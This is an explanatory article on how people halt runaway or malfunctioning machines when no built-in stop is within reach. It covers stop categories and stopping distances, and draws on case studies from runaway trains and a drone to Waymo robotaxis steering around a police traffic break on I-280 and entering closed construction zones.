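# How People Stop Malfunctioning Autonomous Machines When the Stop Control Is Out of Reach

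## What a stop mechanism is and how it can be out of reach

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris when a driverless taxi run by Waymo steered for a gap between their patrol cars. The officers swerved into the gap, and the taxi dropped back into line. The officers had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, according to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

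The officers made an improvised stop, meaning they halted a machine by means its designers did not provide for that purpose. Improvised stops include ramming a machine, blocking its way, holding it down and breaking into it. A runaway machine is one that keeps moving or acting when the people near it want it to stop, whether or not the cause is a fault. The taxi on I-280 may have done exactly what its software directed, but the officers still needed it to stay put.

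Most of the time, people stop a machine with a stop that its designers built in. A built-in stop helps only if it is reachable, meaning that a person who needs the machine stopped can find a working stop, get to it and operate it before the harm happens. Reachability depends on the situation as much as on the machine. For example, somebody walking behind a delivery robot can easily press a red button on its back, but somebody with a foot under its front wheels probably can't.

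### The six steps of stopping a machine

Six things have to go right for a stop button to work, and a failure at any of them can leave the machine running. Several of the examples here come from a technical manual for inspectors published by OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator. The manual describes four accidents with industrial robots and their possible causes.

1. Someone notices the danger. In one of OSHA's accidents, a robot made a movement that the worker programming it did not expect, and struck the worker. Poor visibility from where the worker stood is among the possible causes.
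2. That person finds the control. A user must understand at once how to work an emergency stop, without looking anything up, according to Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function*, a guide from a maker of motors and drives. Even trained people get controls wrong. OSHA describes incorrect activation of the control panel, or of the portable box used for programming a robot, as a frequent worker error.
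3. The person reaches the control. Officers in patrol cars on I-280 could not lay a hand on anything inside the taxi.
4. The signal arrives. A wireless stop button depends on a radio link, and OSHA counts radio-frequency interference among the sources of control faults. A worker can press the right button in good time and watch the arm carry on.
5. The machine halts. Cutting the power does not remove momentum, which is why Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to keep out of a machine's zone of operation while it coasts down. Gravity is a problem too: a robot arm that loses hydraulic pressure can drop on whoever is beneath it.
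6. The machine stays halted. In another of OSHA's accidents, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor then sent the signal to resume, and the robot took up its programmed path and struck the worker.

An improvised stop skips some of these steps. A driver who blocks a vehicle with a car doesn't have to find a button or send a signal. But improvised stops tend to be worse at keeping the machine stopped. A patrol car blocking a driverless taxi holds it only while the patrol car stays there, and doesn't switch off anything in the taxi.

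### Kinds of stop

An emergency stop, such as the red button beside an escalator, is a control that lets a person halt a hazardous machine with a single action. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for this function, requires the stop to be available at all times and to override all other functions in every operating mode. Once somebody has pressed it, the stop must hold until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. Those rules address the step at which OSHA's service worker was harmed.

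ISO also requires the stop button to be designed so that a person can decide to press it without having to consider the effects, but improvised stops have no equivalent. Someone about to ram a vehicle must consider, within a second or two, who is inside it, what lies beyond it and whether the collision will make things worse.

A protective stop is a halt the machine triggers itself when a sensor or guard detects danger. A garage door that stops when something crosses its light beam works this way. In a factory, the sensor may be a pressure-sensitive mat on the floor. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* calls for mats that respond to a 30-kilogram weight on a disc 80 millimetres across. According to the robot safety manual *Robot stopping functions*, the sensor's output feeds a safety input on the robot's controller, which stops the robot.

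A protective stop works without anyone having to find or reach a control, but it depends on the sensor and where the designers put it. In a third OSHA accident, a worker walked into a robot's working area during automatic operation and the robot pinned the worker against a post, possibly because a gap in the perimeter guarding let the worker in without triggering a protective stop. Accidents like this are a good reason for every robot system to have a separate emergency stop that works independently of the protective one, as Microsoft asks. The emergency stop complements the protective stop, and ISO does not allow it to replace guards and other safeguards.

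In a loss-of-signal stop, the machine halts when a required signal or human action stops, so nobody has to reach a button. Many lawnmowers have a bar along the handle that cuts the engine when the user lets go. The industrial version is the enabling device, a grip that a worker holds while programming a robot close to it. OSHA describes a three-position grip that lets the robot move only while the worker holds it in the middle position. Both letting go and clenching stop the robot, which is useful because a frightened person might do either.

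A manual override, found mainly in vehicles, lets a person at the vehicle switch off automated driving and take control, much as a driver taps the brake pedal to cancel cruise control. The override does not stop the vehicle by itself, and a person standing outside has to get in to use it.

A remote operator is a person elsewhere who can advise, immobilise or move a machine over a communication link. An attendant who answers the intercom at an unstaffed car park and raises the barrier from an office across town does a simple version of this job. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* that, since 1 July 2026, California has required driverless-vehicle companies to staff an emergency line on which first responders can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. The requirement covers police and fire crews but not pedestrians.

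### Stop categories

Engineers also classify stops by how the machine comes to rest, regardless of who or what triggered them. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The descriptions in the table follow *Stop Categories*, a reference page from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots. The comparisons are only rough.

| Stop category | What happens | Everyday likeness |
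|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Pulling the plug on a fan, whose blades spin on for a while |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and power goes off once it is still | A treadmill that slows its belt smoothly and then goes dead |
| 2 | The machine halts with power left on | An electric car waiting at a red light |

Category 0 is often not the safest choice. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that when the power is cut, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may swing off its programmed path. Under category 1, the arm stays on its path while it slows. ISO allows either category for emergency stops and leaves the choice to a risk assessment of the particular machine.

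*Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, rules out a category 2 stop for shutting a machine down in a dangerous situation, because the drive still has power. A driverless car waiting behind an obstacle is in a similar state. It is standing still, but its software can move it at any moment. People who walk up to a stationary robot or car and assume it is off are confusing this kind of stop with one that cuts the power.

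These terms all come from factories, so applying them to a street or a restaurant requires some caution. The current ISO standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025) excludes consumer products and service robots in places the public can access. OSHA notes that robots are spreading into food service and delivery. The definitions fit those machines well enough, but the obligations attached to them may not apply.

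### How far a machine travels before it stops

The first five steps all take time, and a moving machine covers ground during each of them. The distance is

d = v(t_notice + t_find + t_reach + t_signal) + v²/(2a)

where d is the distance in metres from the moment the danger arises to the moment the machine is still, and v is the machine's speed in metres per second. The four times, in seconds, are how long a person takes to notice the danger, to find the control and to reach it, and how long the signal then takes to act on the brakes. The last symbol, a, is the rate at which the machine slows, in metres per second squared. The first term is distance at full speed and the second is distance under braking.

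If a delivery robot malfunctions while moving along a pavement at 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, a bystander might need one second to notice that something is wrong, three to spot the stop button on its back and four to catch up with it. If the stop signal then takes half a second and the robot slows at 1.5 metres per second squared, it travels 12.75 metres during the 8.5 seconds of delay and 0.75 metres while braking, for a total of 13.5 metres. An attendant with a finger already on the button would have stopped the same robot in 3 metres.

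Better brakes would hardly have helped the bystander. Doubling the braking rate would shorten the machine's stopping distance by less than 40 centimetres, while a label that cut one second from the search for the control would shorten it by 1.5 metres. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them, because a slow machine covers nearly all of that distance while people are finding and reaching the control.

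The four-second catch-up time is based on a bystander who starts four metres behind the robot and runs at 2.5 metres per second, gaining a metre every second. A bystander who can only walk at the robot's speed of 1.5 metres per second never reaches it, so the formula gives no finite distance, even though the robot has a working stop button.

Braking distance matters more at motorway speed, but delay still accounts for most of the stopping distance. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour) that slows at 5 metres per second squared needs 62.5 metres to brake. If a police officer takes the full 30 seconds that California allows for reaching a remote operator, the car travels 750 metres before the conversation starts.

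The formula assumes constant speed until braking begins and steady braking afterwards. A machine rolling downhill gains speed before braking, so its true stopping distance is longer. The formula also does not cover the last step, because a machine that halts after 3 metres must then stay still to count as stopped.

### Four meanings of "out of reach"

People use the phrase "out of reach" for at least four different situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

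The simplest reason a stop control is out of reach is physical distance. The control may be across a safety fence, on the far side of a swinging arm, or inside a vehicle that is driving away. Moving the control or adding a second one helps in these cases.

Often, though, someone else has the control, such as a remote operator or an owner who has it in a phone app and is elsewhere. The people beside the machine can't stop it until they reach that person and persuade them to act. The formula's t_reach is then the length of the phone call, which more buttons in the remote office would not shorten.

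A stop control can also be within arm's length but unknown to the people present. It may have no label, sit behind a panel, or need a sequence of presses that only the staff have learned. Somebody in a hurry will find it hard to tell such a machine from one with no stop control, and may well start improvising in either case. Investigators should distinguish the two, because a sticker might have been enough to make an existing control usable, while a machine without one would have needed a redesign.

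Finally, the control can be present but not working, for example because a wireless unit has a flat battery or the circuit behind the button has a fault. This may be the worst of the four cases, since people discover the fault only after losing time trying the control. In the pavement example, the robot would have travelled 12 metres by the time the bystander pressed the button, and the bystander would still need another way to stop it.

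More than one of these situations can apply at once. On I-280, the officers were physically distant from any control in the taxi, and Waymo held the remote operators' controls.

### Machines that were not autonomous

Several well-documented improvised stops in the following sections involved machines that were not autonomous, and each is labeled as such. They are included because the stopping problem is largely the same. A person outside a runaway vehicle has to get through the same six steps, and may face the same momentum and locked doors, whether software was driving it or nobody was.

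Unlike a vehicle with nothing in control of it, an autonomous vehicle may steer round an obstacle. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) describes a video in which an officer swerved into the taxi's path and the taxi quickly manoeuvred to get around the patrol car. Cases without autonomy are therefore good evidence about force, braking distance and access to controls, but much weaker evidence about whether blocking will work on a machine that can take another route.

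## Ramming, catching or derailing a runaway vehicle

On 30 September 2019, a catering cart with nobody aboard began spinning in reverse beside an American Airlines jet at Chicago's O'Hare airport. Workers were loading drinks onto the plane when a case of water slid onto the cart's accelerator, according to NBC Chicago's *Meet the Worker Credited With 'Saving the Day in Chicago'*. The cart was an ordinary vehicle with no autonomy. Lifting the case off the pedal would probably have stopped it, but the pedal was inside the cart. Workers tried to reach the cart as it came round but failed because it was moving too fast, according to Nathanson (2019) in *Quick-thinking crew member stops runaway cart from striking airplane on tarmac*.

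The circle was also getting bigger. Kevin Klauer, who filmed the scene from the terminal, thought the cart was heading straight for the aircraft's nose, as he explains in ABC7's *Catering cart loses control at O'Hare International Airport*. Jorge Manalang, a ramp instructor for the regional airline Envoy, ran through the gap between the cart and the plane. He climbed onto a pushback tug, the heavy tractor that shoves aircraft away from the gate, and drove it into the cart's path. The collision knocked the cart onto its side and away from the jet. (Nathanson has him driving a forklift, but Envoy's account and Cook, in *Ground Crew Disables "Possessed" Catering Cart At ORD*, both make it a tug.)

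Ramming suited this cart unusually well because the cart kept coming back to roughly the same place, so Manalang didn't have to chase it, and because a tug can push things far heavier than a cart. Toppling the cart mattered as much as hitting it, since a cart on its side can't drive. The collision may not have freed the accelerator, so an upright cart might well have set off again in a new direction.

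American Airlines reported no injuries among its staff and one ten-minute delay. Accounts differ on whether the cart knocked anyone down. Nathanson describes a colleague pulling an employee on the ground to safety, NBC Chicago reports that the cart narrowly missed people, and ABC7 Chicago mentions only workers jumping aside and pulling each other clear. Nathanson was describing the video, so somebody probably did fall. That is consistent with the airline's statement if the person was unhurt. Manalang could easily have been hurt or killed himself, as people who intervene sometimes are.

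### Catching a freight train

On 15 May 2001, a 47-car freight train run by the railway company CSX left a yard near Toledo, Ohio, with its locomotive at full power and nobody in the cab. The train was not autonomous. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's account, *CSX 8888 Runaway Investigation* (2001), the driver had meant to engage the dynamic brake, which slows a locomotive by using its motors as generators. He didn't finish selecting it, so when he moved the throttle to its highest setting, he got full power instead of full braking. He then climbed down while the train was moving at about 8 mph to reset a switch in the track ahead. When he tried to get back on, the train was moving at about 12 mph and the grab handles were wet. It dragged him about 80 feet before he let go.

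The locomotive had a loss-of-signal stop called an alerter. If the driver doesn't acknowledge it, usually within about 40 seconds, it applies the brakes and cuts the power. But fully applying the locomotive's own brake disables the alerter, and the driver had done so before he got down. The alerter would otherwise have stopped the train. The locomotive's brake was too weak to overcome the engine, and its shoes wore away completely during the run.

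CSX first tried to derail the train, according to the Toledo Blade's *Hollywood widens truth gauge in runaway train flick* (2010). The train ran through a switch set against it and stayed on the rails. It also knocked away a portable derail, a device that railway workers fix to a rail to guide the wheels off it. Derailing the train was risky because two of its cars carried phenol, a toxic chemical. The Toledo Blade (2001) reported the next day that the train had gone through downtown Bowling Green, past the edge of a university, before the second attempt.

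The locomotive also had a stop control on the outside. In News On 6's *RUNAWAY TRAIN stopped after rolling with hazardous material*, a State Highway Patrol spokesman described a plan to throw this emergency switch, which would cut the power. Nobody could throw it by hand on a train moving at nearly 50 mph, so officers tried to trip it by firing shotguns at it. Sergeant Tom Gwinn told CNN (2001) that nobody could think of another alternative to derailing the train.

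Burns (2026) writes in *CSX SD40-2 8888, "Crazy Eights"* that three of the shots hit the fuel cap, which was red like the cut-off button but larger. Burns adds that even a direct hit on the button would probably have failed, because a person has to hold it down for several seconds and a shotgun round strikes it for an instant. Burns was writing 25 years after the event, and the official account does not mention the shooting, so these details are less certain than the rest of the story.

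A second locomotive succeeded after gunfire and a derail had failed. Dispatchers sent a northbound freight train into a siding at Dunkirk, where its crew, Jess Knowlton and Terry Forson, uncoupled their engine and waited. The runaway passed at about 2:05 p.m. and they went after it. By Burns's account they reached 66 mph in a locomotive whose limit was 30 mph when running alone. Near Kenton they caught up with the last car and coupled to it at 51 mph. Knowlton then applied his dynamic brake gradually, because braking too hard could have pulled the train apart. He had little time because the line into Kenton ran downhill through 25 mph curves, past fuel tanks and homes, according to *Runaway Train* (2002).

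At a road crossing south of the town, the train had slowed to about 11 mph. Jon Hosfeld, a CSX trainmaster, ran alongside, climbed aboard and shut the throttle. It was 2:30 p.m., and the train had covered 66 miles (106 km) in just under two hours.

Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so slowing the train from 51 to 11 mph removed about 95 per cent of it, even though the front locomotive was still pulling at full power. The chase crew only slowed the train until Hosfeld, who was on foot, could board and reach the ordinary controls. It was barely slow enough, as the driver had failed to board the same locomotive at 12 mph. If Hosfeld had failed too, CSX had another crewed locomotive ready to move in front of the runaway, an option that the federal investigators called "rather hazardous".

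The investigators blamed a sequence of errors that they thought highly unlikely to recur. A year later, a Federal Railroad Administration spokesman still called the incident "somewhat of a fluke", according to a wire story republished on the website of the train drivers' union BLET. The authorities saw no need to order CSX to change its procedures.

### Cutting the power to the track

A runaway with some of the same features occurred in Boston on 10 December 2015, this time involving a driver-operated Red Line train with about 50 passengers aboard. The train's control handle also serves as a loss-of-signal stop, because the train brakes if the driver stops pressing down on it. The driver had wedged the handle with a microphone cord, according to MBTA's *Final Report #A15-367* (2016), the transit authority's own investigation.

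A signal fault then stopped the train just outside Braintree station, and the control centre gave the driver permission to bypass the signal system. The bypass switch was on the outside of the train, at the front. The driver left the cord in place, with the handle at full power, and did not set the hand brake. When he operated the switch, the train moved off without him, and he cut his leg as it left.

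Every car on the train had emergency brake handles for passengers, and engineers who tested them afterwards found that they worked as intended. The stop apparently failed at the first of the six steps, because the passengers did not know that there was anything to stop. Two of them found the cab empty, but only after the train had come to rest and the lights had gone out. Officials had no way of talking to passengers during the run, according to Talking Points Memo's *Boston Train Coasts Through 4 Stations After Leaving Without Driver*, so they could not ask anyone to pull a handle.

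The driver went back about 750 feet to the station to raise the alarm. Dispatchers told the train ahead to keep moving and skip its stops, and began switching off the electrified rail section by section. They cut the first two sections at about 6:11 a.m., and the runaway stopped at about 6:21, roughly 5.5 miles (9 km) from Braintree. It took that long partly because cutting the power removed only the propulsion, and with nobody to apply the brakes, the train had to coast to a halt.

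WBUR's *'Operator Error' Investigated After Red Line Train Traveled Without One* (2015) reported on the day of the incident that the run lasted about nine minutes. The longer time implied by the MBTA's final report is more believable, because the bypass limited the train to 25 mph, and 5.5 miles at that speed takes 13 minutes.

Two staff members boarded the stationary train, took it out of bypass, applied the hand brake and moved the handle to full brake. The control centre restored power only after that. The handle had still been at full power when they found it, so the train could have driven off again if power had been restored first.

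Railways cut track power for many reasons, but MBTA found that the dispatchers had improvised this stop, using practical judgment outside any established rule or procedure. Property damage came to $500, for a door window that a passenger tried to kick out after the train had stopped. MBTA praised its dispatchers by comparing the outcome with other unattended train movements, which it said had all ended in derailments or collisions. The CSX train neither derailed nor collided, so MBTA overstated the contrast, but the dispatchers did handle the situation well.

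### Derailing a train on purpose

Cutting track power does not stop a diesel train rolling downhill. Early on 5 November 2018, the mining company BHP lost control of a loaded iron-ore train in Western Australia. The train was 2,860 metres long, weighed about 42,500 tonnes and had a driver, so it was not autonomous. The fullest account is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022).

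A cable connector between two cars came apart, and the electronic braking system automatically stopped the train on a slope. The driver got out to apply handbrakes in the dark, but should first have moved the brake handle to a position that releases air from the brake pipe and holds the brakes on pneumatically. The electronic brakes were running on batteries and were designed to release after 60 minutes, which they did. The driver was still applying handbrakes when the train rolled away, and a maintenance crew that had come to help had started applying them to the wrong train.

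The train's protection system detected the movement and requested a protective stop. The request had no effect because the system could not release the air from the brake pipe after the electronic brakes failed to hold. Controllers set a signal ahead to red, which should have triggered the same protection again, but the train passed it at about 80 km/h.

The controllers were in Perth, more than 1,000 kilometres away, but they could operate the track switches remotely. They told the drivers of three other trains to stop, get out and move somewhere safe. At about 5:20 a.m. they set two crossovers, which carry trains from one track to the other, so that the runaway train would have to change tracks at speed. About six minutes later it reached the first crossover at 144 km/h and derailed. It had run 91 kilometres in the 48 minutes since the brakes released.

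Nobody was hurt, but the derailment destroyed 245 ore cars, two locomotives and about two kilometres of track. BHP suspended part of its railway for five days and lost about four million tons of output, according to Bloomberg's *BHP Crew Applied Brakes to Wrong Train Before Runaway Crash*.

A chase locomotive probably could not have saved this train. At 144 km/h, it had nearly fifty times the kinetic energy that the CSX train had when Knowlton coupled to it. Speed probably also helps explain why a switch derailed the train in Australia but not the one in Ohio. The sideways force on a train on a curve rises with the square of its speed, so at 144 km/h it is about three times what it would be at 80 km/h on the same curve. The height and loading of the cars also matter, and a controller can't count on a switch to derail a train.

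### An aircraft and two drone boats

On 13 September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The MQ-9 is remotely piloted rather than autonomous, although by this point nobody was controlling it. Its pilot could normally bring it down, but only over a communication link. Harwood reports in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* that operators could no longer connect to the aircraft and send it commands. A train can be built to halt when it loses a signal, but an aircraft like the Reaper has to keep moving to stay in the air.

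A Reaper drone was on course to leave Afghan airspace when a crewed Air Force plane brought it down in a remote area. U.S. Air Forces Central's same-day announcement, *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), says there were no reports of civilian injuries or damage to civilian property. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) adds details from a New York Times story about leaked military documents. An F-15E fighter disabled the drone's engine with a missile. The drone's controller then regained the link at the last minute and steered it into a mountainside.

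As in Ohio, someone at the normal controls ended the runaway after others had used force, but the Air Force lost the aircraft. The chase locomotive had clearly made it possible for Hosfeld to climb aboard, whereas nothing suggests that the missile restored the link.

The only autonomous machines in these cases are boats, and nobody managed to stop them by force. On 23 June 2025, during a US Navy test, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine came on. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

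The Navy command responsible blamed "an inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault caused it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* attributes the command to a human participant. In August 2025, Reuters cited an unnamed person with direct knowledge who blamed human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boat's own systems and separate autonomy software.

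Towing holds a machine securely only while its engine is off. This vessel had stopped but still had power available, as a machine does after a category 2 stop, and one command set it moving. Many small motorboats have a lanyard that stops the engine if the driver goes overboard, but an unmanned vessel has no driver to wear one.

A few weeks later, in another Navy test, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. After the second accident, the Pentagon paused a contract worth close to $20 million with one of the companies that supplied the autonomy software, Reuters reported. A stopped machine can be in the way of another. The Boston dispatchers and the BHP controllers both dealt with the surrounding traffic before the runaway came to rest.

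### What people needed in order to use force

| Runaway machine | What stopped it | How far it ran | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catering cart | A tug, which overturned it | Several loops beside the plane | A wrecked load of drinks and a ten-minute delay |
| CSX freight train | A second locomotive, then a man in the cab | 106 km in just under 2 hours | Worn-out brake shoes and a slightly injured driver |
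| Red Line train | Loss of track power | 9 km in about 13 minutes | A $500 window and the driver's cut leg |
| BHP ore train | Track switches | 91 km in 48 minutes | 245 cars, 2 locomotives, 2 km of track and lost output |
| MQ-9 drone | A missile, then its remote pilot | Towards the border with Tajikistan | The aircraft |

A second vehicle was decisive in stopping the runaways at O'Hare and in Ohio, and a fighter jet played a large part in Afghanistan. Each time, the vehicle was close enough to arrive in time, and someone nearby knew how to operate it. Manalang happened to have a tug a few steps away. CSX had to find a locomotive on the right stretch of line, clear a path for it and wait for the runaway to pass.

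The controllers in Boston and Perth could stop the trains without going near them because their railways already had the necessary equipment, such as power sections that a dispatcher can switch off separately. Roads have no comparable equipment, and nobody can cut the power to a battery-powered car from a control room or route it into a siding unless the company that runs the car provides the means.

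How much destruction people could accept depended on who was aboard or nearby. BHP could wreck its train because nobody was aboard and the line ran through remote country. Derailing the Red Line train would have been far too dangerous with 50 passengers aboard. CSX fits this pattern less well, since it tried to derail a train carrying toxic cargo in a region full of small towns. It may have been lucky that both attempts failed.

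People with special equipment or authority made all five stops. A passer-by at O'Hare would not have had a tug, and a passer-by in Ohio could only have kept clear of the tracks. These cases are therefore weak evidence that ordinary bystanders can stop a heavy runaway machine by force.

The machines in these cases were also easy to predict. The trains had to follow the rails, the cart kept circling, and the drone was holding a course towards the border. A driverless car can react to the people trying to stop it, sometimes by braking for them.

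## Stopping a self-driving car by getting in its way

A patrol car parked across a road may stop a self-driving car, whose software brakes for things in its path, without a collision. The same patrol car could stop an unbraked lorry only by absorbing the impact. Blocking is therefore the least destructive way to stop a self-driving car from outside, and it needs no tug, locomotive or missile. But the people blocking the car depend on software that may already be going wrong.

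### From obstacle to brakes

A self-driving car senses the road with cameras and, on many models, with radar and lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses. Its software groups the readings into objects, labels each one as a car, a cyclist and so on, and predicts where it will go next. A part of the software called the planner then looks for a path and speed that avoid collisions, obey traffic rules and make progress towards the destination. If something blocks every acceptable path, the car brakes and waits. The planner repeats the search many times a second, so the car can move again as soon as a path opens up.

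Someone who steps in front of the car is setting off its protective stop on purpose, which works only if the software notices them.

Uncertainty can also stop a self-driving car. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company then owned by General Motors, told Fortune (2023) that its cars sometimes enter a "fail state" and pause for long periods when the safest path is unclear. Waymo also gave safety as the reason one of its cars stopped in an intersection, where it held up traffic until staff moved it. Protesters have exploited this behaviour by putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars.

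Blocking the car fails if the software doesn't recognise the obstacle, loses track of it, or determines that the car can get past it. It also fails if the obstacle moves away.

Driver assistance is simpler than full self-driving. Adaptive cruise control follows the vehicle ahead at a set gap, so when that vehicle slows to a stop, the car behind should stop too. In 2018, police officers in California relied on this behavior when they tried to stop a car.

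### The sleeping driver on Highway 101

At about 3:30 a.m. on 30 November 2018, California Highway Patrol officers saw a Tesla Model S doing about 70 mph on Highway 101 in Redwood City. The driver appeared to be asleep, and lights and sirens didn't wake him. The officers suspected that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering and holding the speed. Autopilot needs a driver to supervise it, so the Tesla was not autonomous in the way a driverless taxi is.

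One patrol car held back the traffic behind the Tesla. Another pulled in front and gradually slowed down, and the Tesla slowed with it until both stopped, about seven miles after the officers first saw it. The officers woke the driver and arrested him on suspicion of drunk driving.

The CHP said afterwards that it could not confirm Autopilot was on, and that it had inferred this because the driver was asleep at that speed. This was a good inference, since a car with a sleeping driver rarely stays in its lane for miles unaided. The officers could be much less sure how the system would respond to a patrol car braking in front of it. In January of the same year, a Model S on Autopilot had driven into a fire engine parked on a freeway in Culver City, near Los Angeles, after the vehicle it was following changed lanes.

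Driver-assistance systems at the time were generally better at following moving vehicles than at braking for stationary ones. So slowing down gradually in front of the Tesla was far better than parking across its lane, whether or not the officers knew that.

The braking need not have taken long. A car slowing at a gentle 1 metre per second squared goes from 70 mph to a standstill in about 31 seconds and 490 metres, less than a third of a mile. Trying the siren, working out what was happening and getting into position probably took up most of the seven miles.

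Autopilot was also supposed to have a loss-of-signal stop. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote after the incident that without input from the driver, the car should slow to a stop and turn on its hazard lights. If Autopilot was on that night, this feature had not stopped the car by the time the officers acted. A hand resting on the steering wheel might have counted as input.

The Tesla was easy to block because it followed whatever was in front of it and stayed in its lane, whereas a driverless taxi can change lanes or take another street.

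### Flares, tape and cones

On 9 February 2023, a driverless Waymo taxi drove into the scene of a fatal explosion and fire in San Francisco's Sunset District. A police officer's body-camera footage, described by the local news site Mission Local, shows the taxi creeping towards a hose that firefighters had just filled with water. The officer shouted "No! You stay!" and put a lit flare in front of the taxi, telling a colleague that there would be a lot of smoke.

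The taxi kept moving. The officer radioed a dispatcher to ask whether someone could come and disable it, and said he didn't trust the AI. Officers eventually got the taxi into park in the middle of the intersection, but Mission Local doesn't report whether one of them climbed in or a remote operator helped. The officer then decided it made a useful barricade.

A human driver would have understood the shout and the flare at once. To the taxi, the shout was probably just noise and the flare a small smoking object. Its software may not have treated the flare as a reason to wait. The officer, like those on Highway 101, had to guess what the sensors would respond to, but this guess was wrong.

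Fire crews had similar trouble with Cruise's cars that winter, and one firefighter stopped a car only by smashing its window. Mission Local reports that after a windstorm on 21 March, two Cruise cars drove through warning tape and into the city's fallen overhead transit wires, which carried no current. The wires tangled in the equipment on the cars' roofs, and the cars kept going until the wires pulled tight enough to hold them. The firefighter who wrote the report noted that one car had dragged a wire for half a block without detecting that it had hit anything.

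In other cases, the software detected a hazard and the car drove on anyway. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2026), which Waymo filed in May with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, describes this problem on flooded roads. On faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, even though the water was possibly too deep to cross.

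On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove through gaps in lines of cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

Human drivers stop at a line of cones by convention. The gaps between cones are often wide enough for a car, so a self-driving car's software has to treat the separate cones as a single barrier. A self-driving taxi that would brake for a lorry parked across the lane may still drive through a line of cones with people working behind it.

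As part of its remedy, Waymo improved its cars' ability to recognize construction zones and made them drive more slowly when they detect that they may be in one. It also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had strayed into a zone. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June.

### The traffic break on I-280

The operation on Interstate 280 on 6 November 2026 was a traffic break, which police use to slow or hold back vehicles while somebody clears the road ahead. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars usually join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California and found it confusing the first time, but stayed behind the police.

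The Waymo taxi came up to the line of stopped cars near John Daly Boulevard and tried to get around it. According to Potter, it edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and paused. Several officers then moved their cars to keep it from passing, and one swerved into the opening. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that the taxi drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked that too. It then moved back into the line. No collision was reported.

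Barmann describes the taxi trying to blast past the patrol cars, which is hard to reconcile with accounts of it edging and hesitating. These may be descriptions of different moments, since the taxi made more than one attempt. In either case, it braked for the patrol cars once they blocked its way but did not treat the operation as an order to stay back. Judging from the taxi's movements, its software seems to have handled the patrol cars as slow vehicles it could overtake.

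The officers were improvising and had no contact with Waymo before or afterwards. California's 30-second emergency line for first responders had been in force since July, but an officer holding a line of traffic doesn't have 30 seconds for a phone call when a taxi is approaching. Swerving in front of the car was much faster, but it was risky because it depended on the car braking.

A traffic break needs few officers when human drivers cooperate. Hogan once saw a single officer control six lanes. On I-280, one taxi that didn't comply with the break occupied several officers who were there to protect whoever was clearing the debris. Hogan thought the taxi probably wouldn't have hit anything even if it had got through. That may be right, but people working on a road they believe is closed have less reason to watch for traffic.

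### California's response

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The restriction became public on 17 November and covered both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

The DMV's main stated reason for the ban was that Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones where people were working. It told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that this meant Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety." The officers' encounter with one taxi on I-280 was a supporting reason, though many headlines led with the video of it. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's spokesman as saying the traffic break "also contributed"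 to the order.

In the construction incident that the DMV cited, three Waymo taxis entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates it to 5 November. According to Rivers, Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Those three may be the Burlingame incident under another date, or a separate one.

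The DMV had good reason to put the cones first. The barrier on I-280 worked because officers could move it into the taxi's way. A row of cones can't respond to a car that is about to drive through it, and the workers behind it may have no other protection. The problem had also continued after a recall meant to fix it. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. The entries of 9 November came three days later.

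Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips across the country. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Trips on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

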